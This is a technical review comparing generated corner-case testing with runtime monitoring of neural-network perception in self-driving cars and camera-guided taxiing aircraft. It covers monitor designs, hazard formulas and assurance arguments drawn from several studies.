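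Grewal and colleagues criticise SelfOracle for ignoring the network that drives the car. The two are connected only by having learned from the same images. ThirdEye, a successor to SelfOracle, computes attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence the steering. Grewal and colleagues object that these maps are only a proxy for uncertainty and take considerable time to compute during driving.

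The researchers compared both tools with two measures of disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, on more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures. Some failures came from snow or darkness and others from faults they had injected into the network. An injected fault is hard for an input monitor to detect because the road looks normal until the car begins to drift. The two measures of disagreement detected 6 to 15% more failures than the earlier tools. According to the paper, deep ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with fairly few networks.

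The best method reached an F₃ score of 94%. This score combines precision P and the detection rate R but gives much more weight to detection:

$$F_3=\frac{10\,P\,R}{9\,P+R}$$

A monitor that detects every failure but raises one false alarm for each correct one would still have an F₃ score of 91%. A high F₃ score alone therefore does not show that false alarms are rare, so readers also have to check the alarm counts.

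The result is encouraging, but both studies used the same simulator and networks that steer a car around a nearly empty track. SelfOracle's evaluation also ran on recorded images, so the alarms could not change the car's course. It measured whether a warning would have come in time, but not whether a fallback would have prevented the crash.

### After the alarm

Ferreira and colleagues observe that most monitoring studies don't address what the system should do after the alarm. The usual proposals are to hand control to a person, brake, or switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the network. Each can create a new hazard. A driver may need longer to take over than the situation allows. An emergency stop may suit an aircraft on a taxiway, but it can cause a collision on a motorway. A simpler controller is hard to build when only a neural network can detect pedestrians.

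Some problems allow a milder response. If the monitor can identify the cause, the system may be able to remove haze from the image or use a backup camera. A system that cannot distinguish a car from a truck could fall back on the broader class "vehicle" and keep the same distance from either. If a sign could show a limit of either 30 or 80, the system could choose 30, at least where slow driving is not itself dangerous. These responses work only when a better answer is available. For a sign from a class that the network has never learned, the system needs a fallback that does not depend on what the sign means.

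### Combining monitors

In their survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) conclude that no single monitor covers all the safety risks. Input monitors work well on obvious anomalies but are less reliable on subtle ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Activation monitors can reveal more about an error, though many need a lot of computation. Output monitors are simple, but they can miss errors because networks can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations.

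Of the 16 monitors in the survey's overview, ten look for unfamiliar inputs or shifts in the data, while only three, including one of those ten, look directly for wrong or missing outputs. This imbalance matters because of the results of Guérin and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues report that most monitors based on unfamiliarity produce many false alarms and many misses when judged by the network's errors. They add that published results conflict and that an independent comparison found several methods unsatisfactory despite good results in the original papers. They therefore see no basis yet for a firm ranking.

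Both surveys recommend combining monitors. Suppose a car uses three, each with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and starts its fallback if any of them raises an alarm. If the monitors err independently, the combined detection rate is

$$1-(1-0.6)^3\approx 0.94$$

and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Independence is unlikely when all three learned from the same training images. In the extreme case where they miss exactly the same errors, the detection rate stays at 60%. Henzinger and colleagues tried combining their box monitor with a threshold on the class score and found no combination that was clearly better.

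Combining monitoring signals is more promising when they respond to different weaknesses. One traffic-sign system in Schotschneider and colleagues' survey feeds confidence scores, signs of adversarial changes and saliency maps into another model, which learns when they indicate an error. Training that model requires examples of errors, so the monitor still depends on failures found before deployment.

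## Can generated corner cases test the monitor?

A monitor can miss errors and raise false alarms, so engineers need to test it before deployment too. They can use the same kinds of generator that they use to test the network, but they need to search for different cases. The most dangerous are signs that the network misreads and the monitor accepts.

### Empty corners in the box

The box monitor accepts any input whose activations all lie within the ranges seen in training. Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 1 and always rise and fall together. An input that drives the first neuron to 0.95 and leaves the second at 0.05 is unlike every training image, but both values are within range, so the monitor accepts it.

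Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) search systematically for such gaps in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*. They define a corner as a region of the box where every neuron is within a small distance δ of its lowest or highest training value. They call a corner supported if at least one training image produces activations inside it, and unsupported otherwise.

A box for n neurons has 2ⁿ corners. The researchers monitored 40 neurons in a digit classifier, so the box had about 1.1 trillion corners. The 60,000 training images can support at most 60,000 of them, so almost all are unsupported. That is too many to test, so the researchers prioritize the corners farthest from any training image, where the training data provides the least evidence for the network's answer.

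To measure this distance, their program turns each image's activations into a string of bits. With three bits per neuron, 000 stands for the lowest part of the range and 111 for the highest. The program splits the middle of the range into two halves, 001 and 011. Neighbouring codes differ in one bit, so the number of differing bits, called the Hamming distance, roughly measures how far apart two sets of activations are. With δ = 0.1, four training images of the two linked neurons might give these strings:

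| Activations | String |
|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.08) | 000 000 |
| (0.30, 0.35) | 001 001 |
| (0.60, 0.55) | 011 011 |
| (0.95, 0.97) | 111 111 |

The training images support two of the box's four corners, 000 000 and 111 111. The other two, 000 111 and 111 000, differ from every training string in three bits. If a fifth training image had activations of (0.80, 0.05), its string would be 011 000, only one bit away from 111 000. A search for corners at least two bits from every training string would discard 111 000 and keep 000 111.

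With 40 neurons, the program cannot list the corners one by one. It stores whole sets of strings in a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits in which similar strings share branches. If C is the set of all corners, T the set of training strings and d the Hamming distance, the program computes

$$\{\,c\in C \;:\; d(c,t)>\Delta \ \text{ for every } t\in T\,\}$$

The program does this by enlarging T. For each bit position, it adds a copy of every string with that bit flipped, so one round adds all strings at distance 1. After Δ rounds, it subtracts the enlarged set from C. If the monitor uses several boxes, it also drops any corner that lies well inside another box, because training images may cover that region.

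### From a corner to an image

The search returns a set of activations, but testing the whole system requires an image. Cheng and colleagues first used heat maps to try to find which part of an image causes each neuron's highest and lowest activations, hoping to assemble new images from such parts. The heat maps helped little. On a 20 km/h sign, the area that caused a neuron's highest activations largely overlapped with the area that caused its lowest.

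They then altered existing images by gradient descent, the reverse of DeepXplore's gradient ascent, to reduce

$$\text{loss}(x)=\lVert a(x)-p\rVert_2-\lambda\,J(x)$$

where a(x) is the list of activations, p is a point in the chosen corner, and J is the network's error on the correct class. The first term pulls the activations into the corner, where the monitor accepts them, and the second pushes the network towards a wrong answer. In one example, an altered 1 reached its corner and the network classified it as a 4.

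When δ was small, the search had difficulty reaching a given corner. As the researchers acknowledge, this does not prove that no image can reach it. Only formal verification could settle whether the corner is unreachable, and therefore harmless. The loss also has no term that keeps the image realistic, so people would have to check that an altered 1 is still a 1.

### Making the network less confident in the corners

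Because images are hard to generate, the researchers repair the network without generating any. They keep all the layers up to the monitored one fixed, so that the boxes stay valid, and retrain only the later layers. They train on the original images' activations with their labels, plus points drawn from unsupported corners. The target for each of these points is an equal score for every class, which is 0.1 for ten digits. An input that lands in such a corner would still pass the box monitor, but a second check on the highest class score could reject it.

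For digits, the researchers drew ten points from each of 1,000 corners. Before the repair, the network gave many of these points a high score for one class. Afterwards, it gave every class a score of about 0.1 for these points. Accuracy on the test images barely changed, from 98.80% to 98.84%.

The repair took little effort, but the reported drop in confidence is for corners that the network had just trained on. A thousand corners are less than a billionth of the total, and the experiment does not show whether confidence also fell in the others. The researchers set up the same search for German traffic signs, with 84 monitored neurons, but the paper gives no confidence or accuracy figures for the signs, so the evidence for the repair comes only from handwritten digits.

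### Images with more than one right answer

A speed-limit sign half covered in snow may show 30 or 80, and a careful person may be unable to tell which. More training cannot fix this, because the missing information is not in the image. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input x truly ambiguous if

$$P(c\mid x)>0 \ \text{ for more than one class } c$$

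Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous inputs. Among the 300 handwritten test digits on which a classifier was least certain, the researchers found only 18 that looked potentially ambiguous. A monitor can therefore do well on the standard images without having to handle ambiguity.

The generator, AmbiGuess, trains an autoencoder on two classes at a time, for example 3 and 8. Training separates the codes of the two classes into clusters, and codes from the gap between them produce images with features of both digits. Another part of the model estimates how well a code fits each cluster and turns the result into a label such as "55% 3, 45% 8". For the test set, AmbiGuess keeps only images whose two probabilities differ by at most 0.25. It does not use the tested network or any monitor, so the images should not favour one monitor over another.

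The researchers generated 10,000 ambiguous test images of digits and 10,000 of clothing, and added another 20,000 ambiguous images to each training set. Networks trained on these sets ranked the two intended classes highest for 95% of the ambiguous digits and 87% of the ambiguous clothing. Networks trained only on ordinary images did so for 32% and 14%, so much of the agreement comes from training on images from the same generator. The researchers looked through 300 images from each dataset and judged only a few of the digits to be bad, but they left a larger study with human judges for later.

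Weiss and colleagues then tested 16 monitors on these images, as well as on adversarial images, corrupted images, and images from the wrong dataset, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. They measured each monitor's AUC-ROC, the probability that the monitor gives a random difficult image a higher score than a random ordinary one. A perfect monitor reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for five of the monitors on the digit classifier.

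| Monitor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Wrong dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the class scores | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.97 | not tested | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Surprise, distance version | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Surprise, density version | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The monitors that use class scores were best at detecting ambiguity, while most of those that look for unfamiliar inputs did about as well as guessing or worse. The density version of surprise rated ambiguous images as less surprising than ordinary ones in about 83% of comparisons. This is partly because the training data included ambiguous images, which made such inputs familiar. An ambiguous sign on the road might also look unfamiliar and so set off these monitors. Their poor results show that they cannot detect ambiguity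 itself, but not how many ambiguous signs a car's monitor would miss.

The autoencoder detected nearly all the clothing images shown to a digit classifier, but its score fell from 1.00 to 0.49 when digits were shown to a clothing classifier. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct clothing can apparently reconstruct simple digits too. A team that ran only one of these tests would have judged the autoencoder either almost perfect or useless.

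The study measures how well monitors separate kinds of image, which is the practice that Guérin and colleagues criticise. This is easier to defend for ambiguous images, since a right answer on such an image is partly luck. The researchers conclude that developers need several different monitors to cover all four kinds of input. An obvious pair to try would be an entropy monitor and a surprise monitor.

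### Searching for conditions by their effect

Generated cases can also supply the examples of failure needed to train a monitor. *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) presents two related tools, one to harden the network and one to train a predictor of its failures. Both search for adverse conditions instead of single images. A raindrop on the lens, for instance, has a position, radius and amount of blur. The tools draw the same raindrop on many images and measure how the network performs on them, so a failure points to a kind of raindrop that causes trouble in general.

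The first tool, Enki, looks for conditions with different effects. It describes the network's behaviour under each condition by a list p, which contains a score for each class, the share of active neurons and the pattern of activation. It then computes the average distance to the k most similar lists in its archive:

$$\text{novelty}(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert p-p_i\rVert$$

Suppose accuracy is the only measure, k is 3, and the archive holds conditions with accuracies of 90%, 88%, 85% and 40%. A new raindrop that gives 87% accuracy would have a novelty of 2, and one that gives 60% would have a novelty of about 24. Enki would rank the second raindrop higher even if the two looked almost the same. In each of 50 rounds, it combines and slightly alters the settings of the most novel conditions, and it keeps an archive of 50 conditions. In one run, the archive filled up with large raindrops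 near the centre of the image.

Langford tested Enki on a classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10) with an accuracy of 91%. Accuracy under Enki's raindrops was about 18 percentage points lower than under random raindrops, and 17 points lower than under those chosen by DeepTest, which favours high neuron coverage. With changes in brightness, accuracy was 53 points lower under Enki's conditions than under random ones, but some of these images may have been impossible for anyone to recognise, because the permitted range included complete blackness. For a network that finds objects in KITTI, a collection of images from a car's camera, recall was only 3 to 7 points lower under Enki's conditions than under random ones.

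To make the networks more robust, Langford retrained them with one of Enki's conditions applied to about half of the images in each pass. He scored robustness by how little a condition could change the network's output. On the small photographs, scores were 2.7 to 5.0 higher than the original network's, but only 0.5 to 1.7 higher than those of a network retrained on random conditions. So random conditions alone would have provided about two-thirds or more of the gain.

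### Learning to predict failure

The second tool, Enlil, trains a separate network to predict from a camera image how well the object detector will perform. Langford calls this network a behaviour oracle, but it does not identify the objects in the image. It estimates the properties of the raindrop or fog and then predicts one of three outcomes: the detector's recall falls by more than 5%, its recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%, or neither happens.

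The predictor needs examples of all three outcomes, but random sampling supplies them unevenly. With lens flare on images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a second collection of driving images, random settings produced them in a ratio of about 1:7:55. Langford estimates that a balanced set of 300 conditions would take 6,667 random samples. Enlil, which searches for each outcome separately and again rewards variety, needed 482.

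The next table compares predictors trained on 1,200 conditions from each method, using KITTI images with random simulated weather. Mean accuracy weights the three outcomes equally. The last two columns show how often the predictor warned about a harmless condition, which follows from its accuracy on the third outcome.

| Condition | Mean accuracy, Enlil | Mean accuracy, random | False warnings, Enlil | False warnings, random |
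|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88.3% | 63.4% | 23.6% | 6.8% |
| Lens flare | 81.6% | 70.0% | 15.5% | 5.2% |
| Raindrop | 85.6% | 77.5% | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Rainfall | 63.4% | 57.6% | 72.7% | 28.5% |

Enlil's examples gave a higher mean accuracy than random examples in every row, but more false warnings in three of the four. A predictor trained on a balanced set learns to predict failure about two times in three, although harmless conditions may be far more common. For lens flare on the Waymo images, mean accuracy was 67% for the predictor trained on Enlil's examples and 51% for the one trained on random examples. Weighting each outcome by how often it occurred among random flares reverses the order, to about 75% for Enlil and 85% for random. The random-trained predictor reached 85% largely because it almost never warned, and it recognised only 3.8% of the conditions that mainly affected pedestrians.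 Neither predictor would be a good monitor without further adjustment.

*MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues) describes how a vehicle could use such a predictor in operation. The system compares its current state with a model of its safety requirements and changes its behaviour when a requirement no longer holds. In the demonstration, a small rover moves around a construction site. If recall is predicted to fall by 5% to 10%, for instance in a dust cloud, the rover halves its speed limit near pedestrians and doubles its minimum distance from them. If the predicted drop is larger, the rover stops, and it returns to normal when the view clears.

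This gives the monitor a graded fallback, so a false warning about light dust only delays the rover. The demonstration is a proof of concept that traces how the software responds in a few scenarios. It does not measure how many collisions those responses would prevent.

### Tuning on generated cases

AUC-ROC makes monitors easy to compare because it does not depend on a threshold, but a deployed monitor needs one. Two monitors could both reach an AUC-ROC of 0.97 on the sign reader that makes 200 errors in 100,000 images. The first scores 97% of the errors above every correct output and the other 3% below, so it can catch 194 errors without any false alarms. The second scores 3% of the correct outputs above every error, so it raises 2,994 false alarms before it catches any errors. A useful benchmark therefore also reports the detection rate at a false-alarm rate acceptable for the vehicle.

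Engineers need examples of errors as well as ordinary images to choose the threshold. Real errors are scarce, so engineers may use generated ones, but the monitor may then learn to detect traces of the generator. Suppose a fog filter adds a uniform grey tint that raises the monitor's score to at least 0.7, while clear images score below 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly, but if real fog is patchy and scores only 0.4, the monitor will miss every error that real fog causes.

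Langford's simulated raindrops are round, stay still on the lens and don't bend in light from outside the camera's view, as real drops would. He recommends Enlil only where such differences are insignificant. He tested the predictor on two photographs with real raindrops, and it correctly flagged both. But a predictor that detected only half of all harmful raindrops would pass that test a quarter of the time.

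One safeguard is to include harmless cases from the same generator. A third of Enlil's conditions leave the detector almost unaffected, so the predictor cannot succeed just by recognizing simulated raindrops. Its 72.7% rate of false warnings in rainfall suggests that it may still have reacted mainly to rain. For AmbiGuess, the harmless cases would be clear digits drawn from the middle of a cluster. A monitor that also raised alarms on those would be responding to the autoencoder's style rather than to ambiguity.

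Engineers can also tune the monitor on one generator's images and test it on another's, for example by tuning it on fog added by a filter and testing it on fog from a simulator. They should measure false alarms on real recordings, including ones made in bad weather. The network works correctly in most such recordings, so engineers can do this part of the test without waiting for rare failures.

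## Which reduces hazards more, testing before deployment or monitoring in operation?

Which method reduces hazards more depends mainly on which errors each one removes and on whether the system can respond safely to an alarm.

| | Generated tests and repair | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it can find | Failures under the changes that the generator makes | Inputs, activations or outputs that look wrong in use |
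| When it acts | Before the network can harm anyone | Between the error and the hazard |
| Cost in operation | None | Some computing, plus false alarms |
| Information for repair | The failing image, its seed and the change | A recording, usually without the right answer |
| Fallback | Not needed | Essential |

An alarm in traffic is less useful for repairing the network than a failed test, and an error that the monitor misses raises no alarm to investigate. Engineers can use recordings of alarms as seeds for the next round of tests.

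### The hazard that remains

A simple formula shows when one method does better than the other. Let p be the rate of hazardous errors before any testing, meaning errors that would lead to a hazard if nothing intervened. Testing and repair remove a share r of them. The monitor detects a share d of the rest, and the fallback prevents the hazard after a share s of those alarms. The monitor also raises false alarms at a rate f, and each needless fallback has a probability g of creating a hazard. The residual hazard rate is

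$$H=p(1-r)(1-ds)+fg$$

The first term counts errors that survive the repair and that the monitor and fallback then fail to make safe. The second counts hazards the monitor itself causes. As an invented example, suppose p is 0.001, r is 0.5, d is 0.8, s is 0.95, and f and g are both 0.01.

| Method | Hazards per 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10.0 |
| Testing and repair alone | 5.0 |
| Monitoring alone | 3.4 |
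| Both | 2.2 |

Monitoring alone does better here because the monitor and fallback together stop 76% of hazardous errors, while testing removes only 50%. The advantage is large enough to outweigh the false alarms. In general, monitoring alone beats testing alone when

$$p(ds-r)>fg$$

Modest changes to the values reverse the ranking of testing and monitoring. If the fallback works only half the time, monitoring alone leaves 7.0 hazards per 10,000 images, compared with 5.0 for testing alone. If 5% of needless fallbacks are hazardous instead of 1%, monitoring alone leaves 7.4.

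False alarms also limit how far a monitored system can reduce hazards, because with the original values they cause 1.0 hazard per 10,000 images however good the network is. If testing removed 90% of the hazardous errors, the network alone would cause 1.0 hazard per 10,000 images, and adding the monitor would raise the total to 1.24. A team that greatly improves its network may therefore need to raise the monitor's threshold or choose a gentler fallback.

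The figure of 2.2 for both methods together assumes that testing removes errors the monitor would catch and errors it would miss in equal proportion. Out of 100 hazardous errors, the monitor would catch 80 and miss 20. If testing removes 50 of those 80, the monitor catches only 30 of the 50 errors left. Its detection rate d falls to 0.6, and the residual hazard rises to 3.15 per 10,000. If testing instead removes all 20 errors that the monitor would miss and 30 others, d rises to 1 and the residual hazard falls to 1.25 per 10,000.

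The same amount of repair can thus leave two and a half times as much hazard, depending on which errors it removes. This is a strong reason to search specifically for errors the monitor would miss.

The formula treats all hazards as equally severe and handles each image separately. It also treats the monitor's rates as fixed, although retraining the network can change both rates.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

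If a network fails on one image in 1,000 and its monitor also fails on one in 1,000, the rate at which both fail together is usually higher than one in a million, the product of the two rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some situations are difficult for both components, so a failure of one makes a failure of the other more likely.

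Suppose 1% of images come through an icy lens. The network and the monitor each fail on 10% of the icy images and on no others, so each fails on one image in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures on icy images are unrelated, both fail on

$$0.01\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.0001$$

of all images. That is one in 10,000, or 100 times as many as the multiplication suggests. The general formula for two components A and B is

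$$P(\text{both fail})=p_A\,p_B+\text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

where p_A and p_B are the overall failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities of failure in a particular situation. The covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both. Engineers seldom know its value.

The residual-hazard formula avoids this problem only if engineers measure d on the network's own hazardous errors, because that measurement already includes any tendency to fail together. A detection rate from a benchmark of strange images does not include it, and neither does one measured on generated fog if most of the errors on the road come from ice.

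Littlewood and Rushby also describe a case in which multiplication is legitimate. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems for shutting down its reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail no more than once in every 1,000 occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The second is hard-wired and so simple that it may contain no design faults.

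Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system contains any fault that could make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that a faulty simple system always fails when the complex one does. Both then fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is faulty. Whether the simple system contains a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so it is independent of whether the complex system fails on a particular demand. Hence

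$$P(\text{both fail})\le p_A\,p_B$$

Here p_B is the probability that the monitor has a fault, not its failure rate. A monitor known to miss some errors has a p_B of 1, so the bound is no better than the failure rate of the network alone. This applies to SelfOracle, the box monitors and nearly every other monitor that learns from data. These monitors may still reduce hazards a great deal, but engineers have to measure the reduction rather than calculate it by multiplication.

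Even for a simple monitor, assessors must allow for causes that affect both components, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these. With plausible values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from shared causes. Improving both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the total only to about 10⁻⁵.

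An assessor's doubts about the two components can also be linked. If tests of the complex system reveal a failure, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and so lose confidence in the simple system too. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) handles this by multiplying the two claimed bounds and adding the assessor's doubts about each. An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that their product is below 10⁻⁸.

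For a system in which a monitor watches a working component, Littlewood and Rushby extend the bound to include false alarms:

$$\text{risk}\le c_1(M_1+F_A P_1)+c_2(M_2+F_2 P_2)$$

The first part covers missed failures. F_A is the working component's failure rate, P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that lets it miss a failure, and c₁ is the cost of a miss. The second part covers false alarms and plays the same role as fg. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms, F₂ is the false-alarm rate if such a fault exists, and c₂ is the cost of each false alarm. M₁ and M₂ account for shared mechanisms.

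A P₁ of one in 1,000 would already substantially reduce the risk from missed failures. But the monitor introduces a new risk, false alarms. If these have serious consequences, P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million unless testing shows that F₂ is small.

### Steering an aircraft along a taxiway

Researchers have studied both design-time analysis and monitoring for an aircraft that taxis by camera. In Boeing's experimental system, a network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

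Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely this aircraft is to stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. They could not model every possible picture, so they replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. To build it, they ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often each true heading or position led to each estimate. For example, of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft was heading right, the network classified 1,017 as right, 744 as straight and 211 as left, which gives probabilities of 0.516, 0.377 and 0.107. A program called a probabilistic model checker then modelled the aircraft's movement step by step, from its true state to the network's estimate, the steering command and the next state.

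The researchers made a second version of the model with a runtime guard. The guard checks the activations in TaxiNet's later layers against rules meant to identify estimates that are wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another one, and after ten rejections in a row it switches to a safe state. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. On those, TaxiNet identified the heading correctly 76% of the time, compared with 70% on all images.

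The paper reports that the guard lowered the probability of both kinds of failure. Readers can use the paper's tables and steering rules to calculate the figures by hand for the first three steps from a start on the centre line, heading straight.

| Version | Turned too far | Left the taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| Without guard | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| With guard | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The guard more than halved both probabilities, although it rejected only 34% of the images whose heading the network got wrong (1,143 of 3,333). It also rejected 11% of those the network got right. Much of the benefit came from reducing one dangerous mistake, in which the network reports that an aircraft is heading left when it is heading right, and the controller may then turn it even farther right. The network made this mistake on 10.7% of the right-heading images without the guard, and on 4.8% of those that the guard accepted.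 A monitor's overall detection rate can therefore understate its effect on safety if the monitor catches the most dangerous errors more often than others.

These percentages are useful for comparing the two versions, but they are not accident rates for a real aircraft. The model uses only five positions and three headings, and it draws a new random error at every step. It also treats repeated images as independent, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is

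$$0.179^{10}\approx 3\times 10^{-8}$$

Low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, so the system would give up far more often than it does in the model. The modelled aircraft also stays where it is while the camera takes another image, but a real one keeps rolling.

The same model can also estimate the effect of a repair. Suppose retraining reduced the dangerous confusion of right with left from 10.7% to 4.8%, with the avoided mistakes becoming correct answers and nothing else changing. Without a guard, the probability of turning too far within three steps would be 0.8%, the same as with the guard, and the probability of leaving the taxiway would be 0.5%. The repair is hypothetical, but in this case making one well-chosen type of error less common could reduce these hazards nearly as much as the guard.

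Păsăreanu and colleagues compare a guarded network with an unguarded one. They do not compare the guard with an equal effort on testing and repair, and neither do the other taxiing studies described below. These studies show ways to use both methods, but not which one reduces hazards more.

*Closed-loop Analysis* does provide information that developers can use to repair the network. TaxiNet was best on images taken on the centre line, probably because most of its training runs followed that line. It also seemed to do better when the aircraft was heading left than right. Developers could collect more training images taken while the aircraft is heading right or is off the line.

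### From worst-case analysis to tests and alarms

Probabilities measured on one set of images may not hold in different weather. The analysis in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids relying on them by allowing TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. It then works out which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft within its limits. The result is called the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety.

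Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describes two uses for this condition. A monitor can check the network's estimates against it and switch the aircraft to a safe state when they violate it. Engineers can also use it as a test criterion. For example, when the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to one side and its heading is off by more than about 12 degrees in the same direction, the condition allows the network to wrongly report that the position is central or that the heading is straight, but not both. A test based on this rule would exclude some errors the controller can tolerate and focus on those that could take the aircraft off the taxiway.

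Pasareanu notes that the monitor keeps the aircraft safe by stopping the system whenever the estimates violate the assumption, but this also prevents the aircraft from operating. In terms of the residual-hazard formula, the monitor has a high detection rate and possibly a high false-alarm rate. False alarms may be acceptable on an empty taxiway, but less so on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

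A demonstration at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment company, used a more gradual fallback. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three independent ways to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, using GPS, motion sensors, and conventional image processing that finds the painted line. The system uses whichever estimate it rates most accurate at the time. A separate component chooses between normal speed, slowing down and stopping. Engineers generated this component, and a proof that it is correct, from a formal specification. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

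To provoke errors, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that intervention can work with a bad network, but Cofer does not give failure rates with and without the monitors.

An aircraft with a trustworthy GPS estimate can still need the network, because GPS can drop out and a monitor only has to recognise when the aircraft is getting too close to the edge, not steer it smoothly. Cofer raises the harder question of whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

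In He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), test results determine what the monitor does. Their program, SYSAI, runs the taxiing system in a flight simulator. Each run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI uses earlier results to choose the next test, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

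He and Schumann compared two networks, one that was good overall but slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the line, and another that was better on that side but made large errors far out on the other. Both worked well enough in the complete system because the controller tolerated their errors. The researchers turned their findings into rules for a runtime monitor, which switches to the other network when the current one is unreliable in the present situation, and to a trusted fallback when neither is good enough. According to the paper, the monitor and switch need far less computing than the networks.

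This arrangement makes testing useful even when the team cannot repair a weakness, because they can write a monitor rule for it instead. However, the rules cover only the weaknesses that testing found. If no simulated run included a wet taxiway, the monitor would have no rule for which network to trust on one. The monitor also has to estimate the aircraft's situation from sensor data, because it lacks the true position that the simulator supplied during testing.

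### The case for testing first

Testing before deployment finds failures without endangering anyone, and a successful repair protects every vehicle that uses the network. The repair also helps where a vehicle has no safe fallback, as in the fast lane of a motorway. When s is low in the residual-hazard formula, even an excellent monitor reduces the hazard only slightly, and testing is the better choice.

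The difficulty is showing that few enough failures remain. Littlewood and Rushby explain why aviation's targets are so strict. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If each of ten systems has ten failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, the probability of each condition must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

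By the 3/n rule, demonstrating such a rate would require about three billion hours of random testing without a failure, or 10,000 years for this fleet. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for supporting claims down to about one failure in 10,000 demands. Generated corner cases can make the network much more reliable than that, but they cannot be used to prove it because they are not random samples. A sign reader that only advises a human driver has a far less demanding target, so testing alone may be enough for it.

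### The case for a guarded architecture

If tests cannot show that a network is safe enough, engineers can design the rest of the system so that the network does not need to be that safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the principle that engineers should understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they want to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured, that guard against its mistakes. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that attention is shifting from the safe use of AI to safe AI when it should shift in the opposite direction.

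Aviation already uses this approach. Littlewood and Rushby cite guidelines under which a system can reach level A, the highest assurance level, by combining a main component at the less demanding level C with a monitor at level A. Engineers then concentrate the most expensive checks on the monitor, which is the smaller component. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends a similar division, allowing machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards, because the guards need more assurance than the sensor and learned ones might be impossible to verify.

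This division is harder to make in cars. A taxiing aircraft can check its position by GPS, but a guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians must first detect them, which usually takes another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that guards which need perception are hard to assure. Two networks that learned from similar images may miss the same person, and the product bound does not apply because neither network could plausibly be free of faults. In their guidance *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov likewise write that the benefit of redundancy in general depends on how strongly the components' failures are correlated. They mention the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

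A monitor can also follow its specification and still make matters worse. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The alarm triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Proving the monitor's software correct would not have helped, because a fast roll did not reliably indicate faulty data.

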